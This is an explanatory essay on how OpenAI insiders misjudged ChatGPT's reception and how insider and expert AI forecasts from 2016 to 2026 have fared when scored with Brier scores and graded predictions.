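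The sources disagree more seriously about the highest guess. The Atlantic's figure of 100,000 comes from one employee's memory, but The Verge reported that somebody suggested a million and that colleagues called this wildly optimistic. There may have been two polls, or the employee may not have seen every guess. The Verge does not name the person who guessed a million or give their reason. OpenAI had about 300 employees, and if enough of them guessed, one would probably be near the truth by luck. The other guesses in the Slack poll are better evidence of what employees expected, and they were 20 to 100 times too low when compared with a million.

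Hao's book adds that the infrastructure team provided enough server capacity for 100,000 users, to be safe. This is better evidence than the bets, because a wrong bet had no consequences. It suggests that the people who ran the site considered 100,000 a cautious upper limit. Users in Japan brought the site down within hours of launch, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep.

OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's success was probably real, because the limited server capacity and Brockman's forecast are hard to explain otherwise. But the story also suits the company. Kahn mentioned the cynical view that OpenAI had timed the launch to help it raise money, which the company denied, and some critics thought the release reckless. Both criticisms are weaker if OpenAI expected little to happen.

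### Counting the users

Brockman announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days. OpenAI had the sign-up records, and nobody seems to have disputed its count. The count included everyone who had tried the chatbot, many of whom may not have come back.

The famous figure of 100 million users after two months is an estimate. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) gave it "according to some estimates". It came from analysts at the bank UBS, who used Similarweb's estimates of website traffic to calculate that 100 million people used ChatGPT at least once in January 2023. Many newspapers then called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer app in history.

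| Date | Users | Who measured or estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 1 million in total | OpenAI |
| Early 2023 | More than 5 million | Forbes |
| Two months after launch | More than 30 million | Reported by The Verge, which gives no source |
| January 2023 | 100 million in the month | UBS, from Similarweb's data |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week | OpenAI |

Estimates of ChatGPT's user numbers in early 2023 differ by as much as a factor of twenty. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) gives the lowest as the magazine's own estimate. Some of the gap comes from timing and from what each figure counts, since a traffic estimate may count someone with a phone and a laptop twice. The UBS figure could easily be too high. But OpenAI was reporting 100 million weekly users by November 2023, so at worst the UBS analysts dated that growth too early.

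Who was right matters little for judging the insiders, because even the Forbes estimate is 50 times the highest guess in the betting pool, though the pool covered only the first week.

### Who expected more

On launch day, after announcing ChatGPT on Twitter, Altman wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think", and that people would talk to a computer and get what they wanted, "for increasingly complex definitions of 'want'!" Later in the thread he predicted helpful assistants soon, then systems that do tasks on their own, and eventually systems that discover new knowledge. He called ChatGPT an early demo with a lot of limitations.

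Altman's thread shows that he did foresee the technology's significance. It is public and dated, and he wrote it before he could know how people would respond. He put the stages in an order that has held up so far. But he gave no dates beyond "soon", "later" and "eventually", he was selling the technology, and he didn't predict that this demo would matter so much.

Altman's other remarks suggest that he shared most of his colleagues' expectations about ChatGPT's reception. At an investors' event on 12 January 2023, he said he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". If that includes users, he would have expected about 100,000 in five days, the same as the highest guess in the betting pool. He said this after the launch, but he was admitting an error.

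Altman also misjudged what would happen next. Andrew Mayne, the host of OpenAI's podcast, attended the company's 2022 Christmas party, several weeks after the launch. He recalled Altman telling the staff that it had been exciting to watch but that, the internet being the internet, interest would die down. Mayne said he thought everyone there had felt the same. Nobody seems to have expected the growth to continue, although by then they could see the sign-ups, the error messages and the newspaper coverage.

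OpenAI's financial projections were also too low. Documents that Kahn saw in January 2023 forecast revenue of \$200 million for that year and more than \$1 billion for 2024, up from just under \$30 million in 2022. These projections took account of ChatGPT's success, and companies usually show investors their more optimistic numbers. In December 2024 The Verge put ChatGPT's revenue at \$4 billion, so even a forecast of thirtyfold growth in two years was too low by a factor of about four.

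Schulman's expectations were closer than most. In March 2023 he told Will Douglas Heaven, for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), that he had expected the chatbot to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not "this level of mainstream popularity". This is believable because he had pushed for an early release of a general chatbot. Liam Fedus, who also helped build ChatGPT, said that the private trial had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the product, but that he had thought the odds were against it because so many general chatbots had failed.

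That last argument gave the staff good reason to think a modest result most likely, since most earlier chatbots had disappointed people. Their mistake, judging by the reply to the person who suggested a million, was to treat a huge success as hardly possible. Nobody seems to have written down a probability for it, so their forecasts can't be scored more exactly.

### Why the builders misjudged it

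The builders' most common explanation is that they were used to the models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world sometimes". Chen said in 2025 that people who build models adapt to them quickly and find it hard to put themselves in the place of someone who hasn't.

Brockman gave Stratechery a more specific explanation. He said his "prediction error" was about whether people would love GPT-3.5. Once OpenAI had GPT-4, he said, the staff saw only the flaws in the older model. The timing fits, since OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn, soon after GPT-4 finished training.

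Knowing about GPT-4 may have made OpenAI's staff worse at predicting how the public would receive ChatGPT. Staff judged ChatGPT against GPT-4, which had not been released. Most people had barely seen the model behind ChatGPT and would compare it with Siri or the customer-service bot on their bank's website.

But familiarity with GPT-4 can't be the whole explanation, because people who had never seen it didn't foresee ChatGPT's success either. Thousands of outside developers had used models from the same family, but no prediction by any of them of a hundred million users has become well known. OpenAI's testers were new to the chatbot, and Brockman remembers them as lukewarm about it.

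The builders also blame weak feedback from those testers, but their accounts differ. The Verge reported that the team gave the prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and that about 10% of them used it every day. Brockman remembers about 200 testers whom OpenAI had to pay. These may have been separate groups. Schulman told Heaven that the testers had positive impressions, while Brockman told Kahn that they hadn't embraced the prototype.

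Ten per cent of 50 people is five people, so the true rate in a larger group of similar people could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Turley also emailed every tester every day to ask how it was going, which probably encouraged some of them to use the chatbot. Two of the heavy users were start-up founders who kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day.

Even a bigger trial could have shown only how often people would use ChatGPT once they had it, not how many would seek it out, which was what the staff were betting on. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers in the days after the launch. Fifty scattered testers using a private prototype couldn't have set off that kind of public sharing.

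Before the launch, the 10% had looked like a reason for doubt, but the team later took it as a sign that ChatGPT had staying power. Fischhoff's students similarly gave a fact more weight after learning how the war had ended. The number would have been useful if the team had set a threshold in advance, such as a rule that 10% daily use meant a hit and 3% meant a failure.

Schulman and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, attributed ChatGPT's success largely to ease of use. Schulman said that its abilities on standard tests were not substantially different from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and better at working out what people meant. Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. The argument is strong because two products with about the same ability had very different receptions. It also explains why insiders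 were badly placed to forecast ChatGPT's success, because they measured progress with tests of ability, and scores on those tests had barely changed.

A chat window was not enough by itself, however. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on the web in August 2022, free to adults in the United States, and it made little impression. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft developers' conference in spring 2022 and, according to The Verge, generated almost no buzz. The model had to give good answers, and people had to be able to try it. ChatGPT seems to have been the first widely available product that did well enough on both. OpenAI's staff had seen both parts separately, so no missing technical fact kept them from predicting the effect of combining them.

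Free access probably helped for the same reason. OpenAI charged nothing during the preview, although Altman said that each chat cost it "single-digit cents" in computing. The Verge found Reddit users who were shocked that it was free. But price had not been much of a barrier before, because since late 2021 people in most countries had been able to open a developer account without waiting and spend some free credit on GPT-3. They did have to find the page and know how to write a prompt. People also subscribed quickly after OpenAI introduced a \$20 monthly plan in February 2023, so many had reasons to want ChatGPT besides its being free.

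Leike was the most candid of the four. More than three months after the launch, he told Heaven, "Like, honestly, we don't understand." His view is probably the most trustworthy, because the tidier explanations came after the builders had had time to think, and they fit ChatGPT better than they fit the chatbots that failed.

The team that built ChatGPT foresaw its faults well. The launch post warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, used too many words and could give a different answer when someone rephrased a question. Users soon complained about the first two. Leike said the team had known people would find ways round its safeguards. But Schulman admitted he had underestimated how much people would care about the chatbot's politics. So the team was better at predicting the model's mistakes, which it could test for, than at predicting which ones the public would mind.

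### Reactions at Google, at Meta and from Bill Gates

Google's leaders reacted with alarm. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red", though chief executive Sundar Pichai later said he had not issued one himself. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced a public chatbot called Bard, built on LaMDA.

Google had held LaMDA back for years, and the model can't have become much safer in the ten weeks before this response. Google's managers had instead changed their estimates of how many people wanted a chatbot and what would happen if they got it from someone else. The safety worries were still sound. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet, its parent company, lost about \$100 billion in market value in a day.

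In January 2023 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a group of journalists and executives that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques, though he thought it well put together. He said that several other companies had very similar technology, and that Google and Meta had more to lose from a system that makes things up. One of Meta's own models had publicly embarrassed the company two months earlier, and many people attributed his remarks to envy.

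LeCun was right about the techniques, though, and the people who built ChatGPT agreed with him. Fedus told Heaven that the team hadn't wanted to oversell it as a big fundamental advance. LeCun and OpenAI's staff were good at judging how new the science was, but this didn't help them predict how people would respond, because most users had no idea what was new.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had private access to OpenAI's work, though he was on neither company's staff. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to train a system that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American school pupils take for university credit. He wrote in March 2023 that he had expected this to take two or three years. OpenAI showed him the result in September 2022. GPT-4 got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote answers to six open questions, and an outside expert gave it a 5, the top mark.

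Gates's forecast was wrong by at least a year and a half, even though he had been told more than almost anyone outside OpenAI. Some of his error probably came from not knowing how far along GPT-4 already was. OpenAI's staff said they were stunned too. Brockman recalled that for a week after GPT-4 finished training, he could feel the reality of something they had only dreamed about, partly because of its biology score.

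The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also gives the score of the older GPT-3.5, a 4, which is a comfortable pass. Gates had expected to wait years for a system that could do roughly what GPT-3.5 could, and OpenAI's own staff were already tired of that model. Forbes quoted him in early 2023 as saying AI was "every bit as important as the PC, as the internet". By then he had seen GPT-4, while the public had seen only ChatGPT.

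## Insider forecasts scored and disputed, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT led staff at AI laboratories to make public forecasts. Over the next three years they told journalists, investors and governments what to expect, sometimes with dates, and critics began to argue that nobody should defer to them. Some of those dates have now passed, and researchers have scored larger sets of forecasts by other kinds of experts.

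### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made one of the best-known cases for trusting insiders. The team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over allegations that he had leaked sensitive documents, according to Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of lecture slides about his work. In June he published the essays the slides describe, which claimed that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was about to happen.

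He explained his reasoning in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. The compute used to train leading models had grown about threefold a year, and better algorithms had made each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about ten every year. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning fixes such as human feedback and access to tools that let a model use abilities it already has. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. That would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

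The two trends alone give a 10,000-fold increase in four years. The last factor of ten would probably require a computing cluster costing more than \$100 billion, which Aschenbrenner called plausible but less likely than a smaller one.

He also pointed to the sceptics' forecasting record. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a test drawn from high-school competitions. Its creators thought bigger models alone would not be enough, and machine-learning researchers in a survey predicted little progress. A year later the best score was 50%.

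Aschenbrenner's argument gives more reason to accept insiders' conclusions than to defer to their judgment. His compute figures came from Epoch AI, an outside research group, and anyone could extrapolate from the public data. By his own account, the few who predicted correctly stood out because they trusted the trend. He relied on insiders' word mainly about the "data wall", the worry that developers would run out of text to train on. Dario Amodei had guessed on a podcast that this would not stop progress, and Aschenbrenner noted that laboratories no longer published their research on the problem.

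### The case against deferring

In December 2024, Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor advised journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders' forecasts, especially about AI's effects on society. The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. The three writers based their advice on claims about information, expertise, incentives and the industry's change of mind on scaling.

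They put insiders' lead at a few months at most, because so many companies are close to the state of the art and some publish their models, and they thought a lead that small mattered little in a three-year forecast. They added that insiders had long hinted at secret knowledge, but that the whistleblowers who came forward were mostly speculating like everyone else. The whistleblowers did reveal new information about OpenAI's safety procedures.

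A defender of insiders could answer that many useful forecasts cover less than three years. If progress is steady, a six-month lead covers a sixth of a three-year forecast and half of a one-year forecast. The lead can be longer than a few months, since OpenAI had GPT-4 about seven months before the public did.

Rivals have stayed close since then. A commenter on *How did Leopold do*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's essays, estimated that open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen were about three to six months behind the frontier in 2026. This estimate covers only released models, so it does not show how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

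Narayanan and colleagues argued that universities have as much expertise as companies, and that extending a trend takes little expertise anyway. They thought technical people tend to be overconfident because they neglect business and social factors, such as whether a bigger model will pay for itself. The OpenAI staff who bet on how many people would use ChatGPT made this kind of error.

Academics, however, can seldom afford to train a leading model, so they don't learn what fails at that scale. Narayanan and colleagues came close to conceding this. They wrote that nobody could conclude that scaling was over without evidence that many new ideas had failed, and gave training on YouTube videos as an idea that might work. They did not know whether anyone had tried it, though Google's researchers presumably knew.

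The release of o1 in September 2024 was a partial test of whether insiders have expertise that outsiders lack. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train this model to work through a problem before answering, and it kept the details secret. DeepSeek published R1, a model of the same kind, four months later, so OpenAI was not alone in having the expertise. But DeepSeek's staff were also insiders in the loose sense, so their success is weaker evidence about what academics know.

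The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Ilya Sutskever promoted scaling when OpenAI needed money to scale. By November 2024 he was running a start-up with much less capital, and he told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to one of "wonder and discovery". Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest, since three months after his essays appeared he founded Situational Awareness, an investment firm that expects AI to drive market returns over the next decade.

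A forecast that serves the speaker's interests can still be right. Anthropic's investors wanted to hear that a shortage of data would not stop progress, and models have kept improving since Amodei said so. Aschenbrenner, as an investor, loses money if he is wrong, which gives him a reason to be accurate that a chief executive raising funds does not have. Critics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor had just published a sceptical book, *AI Snake Oil*, and a sudden leap in AI would have embarrassed them. A forecaster's interests are a reason to discount a forecast, but readers can judge how much to discount it only from the forecaster's track record.

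Finally, Narayanan and colleagues argued that industry leaders had assured everyone that scaling would continue, then abandoned the idea almost overnight with very little new information. They took this as proof that insiders cannot foresee how AI will develop.

Insiders could reply that they had given up one method but kept the forecast. They had doubts about training ever larger models on ever more text, but they turned to "inference scaling", which means spending more compute while a model is answering. Besides, a good forecaster should change their mind after disappointing private results. The leaders' public confidence then rose just as abruptly. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, in December 2024. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and Demis Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away, though he had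 spoken of ten the previous autumn.

Progress continued after the reversal. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the longest software tasks the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A correction in March lowered recent figures by up to 20%, but that month METR also tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours.

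Narayanan and colleagues called it premature to declare scaling dead. They expected quick gains from inference scaling, especially in "agents", programs that carry out a task over many steps, and they were right, without access to private results. They also expected the gains to be large in mathematics and coding but small in writing. The insiders were right that progress would continue, but in 2024 they had publicly backed a different route to it, as Sutskever had in 2017 when he bet on self-play.

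### The Brier score

The dispute over deference is partly about accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no events is the Brier score. A forecaster gives each event a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, so lower is better.

Suppose an employee of an AI company makes four forecasts for the coming year:

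| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | (*p* − *o*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next model passes a law exam | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| The company releases it by June | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| A regulator blocks it | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| A rival matches it by December | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |

The four penalties add up to 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.90 / 4 = 0.225. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, and someone who picked probabilities at random would average about 0.33.

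An employee minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. It rises to 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100% and to 0.25 if she hedges at 50%.

A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get close to zero by predicting that the Sun will rise, so a fair comparison needs several people to answer the same questions.

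### Researchers in 2016 and Brundage in 2017

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to name the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a hit song. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the median answers about six and a half years later. He judged that 10 of the tasks had become feasible, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.19.

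Levermore then recalculated the score as if the researchers had answered differently:

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.19 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every task arrives 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| Every task 1.5 times slower or faster | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The researchers therefore had some idea of both the overall pace and which tasks would be done first, but their advantage was modest. Someone who knew only that about 31% of the tasks would be done, and assigned every task that probability, would have scored 0.21.

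Levermore warned that he had to judge some outcomes himself, and that the true number of completed tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He also warned that he counted only public achievements, so he may have missed tasks that a laboratory completed in secret. Finally, he rounded probabilities down, which made the researchers' forecasts look slightly worse than they were. For example, if they gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 10, he treated the chance after five and a half years as 10%.

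The wording of a question also affects the forecast. When the survey asked for the year in which AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty hit, the median answer was 10 years away. When it asked for the chance of this within 10 years, the median answer was 27.5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears.

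The survey tests the research field as a whole, and most people who publish in machine learning have no access to a leading laboratory's private results. According to Levermore, respondents underestimated progress in text generation and coding and overestimated it in game-playing and robotics. The largest laboratories were about to concentrate their money on text and code.

At the start of 2017, Miles Brundage, who had correctly favoured AlphaGo before the Seoul match, published forecasts for the year, each with a probability. A year later he worked out his Brier score and published the whole calculation in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He scored 0.22, which he described as better than chance, "but barely".

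His sum seems to contain a small mistake. He decided not to count one forecast because it depended on another that had already failed, but the calculation still includes its penalty. Without that penalty, his score is 0.21.

He overestimated progress in every forecast he got wrong. He had given a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved and a 70% chance that a program would greatly outperform people at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, but neither happened. He wrote that in both cases he had deferred too much to a few experts who were optimistic about AI. He was not yet working at a laboratory (he joined OpenAI later in 2018) and had no product to sell, so commercial interest can't explain his optimism. He noted that some of his forecasts had no upper limit, so they could only have been wrong by being too optimistic.

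Brundage's best forecasts came from extending trends. For example, he gave an 80% chance that the best program's median score across dozens of Atari games would reach 300 to 500% of a human tester's. A DeepMind system called Ape-X reached 434%, partly because it used much more compute than earlier programs. The best system using a similar amount of compute to those earlier programs reached only 223%.

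### A tournament and a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, ran a larger comparison in 2022. It recruited 169 people, some of them experts in AI, climate or another subject and others "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known when it was written.

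On four questions about AI, it gave the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

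If these were yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both far worse than a coin toss. There were only four questions, and a single surprise about the pace of AI would affect them all, but both groups clearly expected too little progress, the experts by a smaller margin.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress, and this weakens the case that expertise explains the experts' better AI forecasts. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was about 0.01 million. The experts also expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$3.50, while the superforecasters expected \$4.50. The actual cost was \$7.50. One simple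 explanation for the AI results is therefore that experts are optimistic about their own field, and optimism happened to be right about AI.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, the result is good evidence for Narayanan and colleagues' claim that crude extrapolation doesn't need much expertise. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend.

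The institute found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores were therefore little reason to place more trust in someone's views about the distant future.

In 2025 the institute started a standing panel of computer scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It surveys them repeatedly, so it can see who changes their mind and in what direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a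 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. If the claim holds up, the panel's question could be settled many years before 2040.

The panel has already been too cautious at least once. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. The improvement was therefore smaller than it looks, but the panel's forecast was still five years too late.

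*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, whose longer forecasts were still much later than the insiders'. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey's definition required AI to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Amodei's January 2026 forecast of one to two years was for a system he described differently, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of two decades.

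In an interview, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that two or three people with AI would be running a billion-dollar company in about two and a half years, and Altman thought it could happen sooner. The institute also asked its panel a similar question, which was when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth at least \$10 billion. The median expert gave that an even chance by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Because the panel's question set a much higher bar, both forecasts could turn out right.

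None of these scores shows whether laboratory staff forecast better than outsiders. No published scoring seems to compare the accuracy of laboratory staff, academics and superforecasters on the same questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) came closest, surveying employees of AI companies separately from economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. But the survey was about AI's future effect on the American economy, and it compared the groups' beliefs without scoring their accuracy.

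### Insider forecasts that have come due

Without such a comparison, the remaining evidence is a handful of public forecasts by current laboratory leaders and people who had recently left. The latter include Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whose AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, in April 2025. The project later graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In *Situational Awareness*, the writer Edison (2026) graded Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

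| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | At Anthropic, "more than 80%" in May 2026 | Amodei called it correct, but Anthropic's later figure suggests it was late |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Wrong, by the same figure | No outside judge |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025: 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | The forecasters themselves |
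| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: open-source models fade | No exact date | Wrong so far | Edison |
| Altman, October 2025: an automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Declared met on 6 September | OpenAI |

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't say whose code. In February 2026 he told Patel that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and some other companies, and that people had misread it as being about how many engineers companies would need.

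Anthropic's figures make his claim hard to accept in full. *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, and Anthropic would probably have said so if the share had passed 90%. A model could have written 90% of the lines on some teams, or if code that engineers threw away is counted, but nobody outside Anthropic can check. The software industry as a whole has no agreed measure.

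The forecast was still more informative than predicting no change. Claude's share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so it rose by about 80 percentage points in little more than a year. Amodei foresaw the capability and most of its size, but his forecast missed its six-month deadline by at least eight months. He gave no probability, so the forecast has no Brier score.

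The clearest miss is the AI Futures Project's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. The best score was 72% when the group predicted 85% by mid-2025, and it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also predicted too high a score, 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%. Flaws in the test may explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI audited 138 of its hardest problems in February 2026 and reported that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers.

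The group's result on its other main measure depends on which version of its forecast is used. The group compared METR's figures with the pace of progress its scenario required. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as its model had actually implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as its published graph showed. The group said the graph contained an error and graded itself mainly on the corrected version. That may well be right, but readers in 2025 had only the published graph, and anyone who judged the forecast by it would have counted a second miss.

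Edison rated three of Aschenbrenner's forecasts on track, one clearly wrong, two still open and two too early to grade. The three on track were the general trend in capability, the pace of scaling and companies' spending, all of which anyone could have projected from public data. The forecast of AGI by 2027 is still open. The one rated wrong was about whether rivals who published their models would keep up, which depended on decisions in other companies and in China. These grades are one person's opinion. Edison asked others to check them and disclosed that AI had probably written more than 30% of the post.

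In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an AI research intern, which he said it might "totally fail" to meet. He also set a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike an outside forecaster, a company can meet its own goal by spending more on it or by choosing a definition it has already met. Altman had not said how anyone would test whether a system counted as an intern.

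When OpenAI declared the goal met, it defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Interns need supervision, so this fits the word "intern" reasonably well, but it is less autonomy than many people would expect from "automated". OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the measurements and announced the result, so outsiders can say only that the company met its own target on time by its own account.
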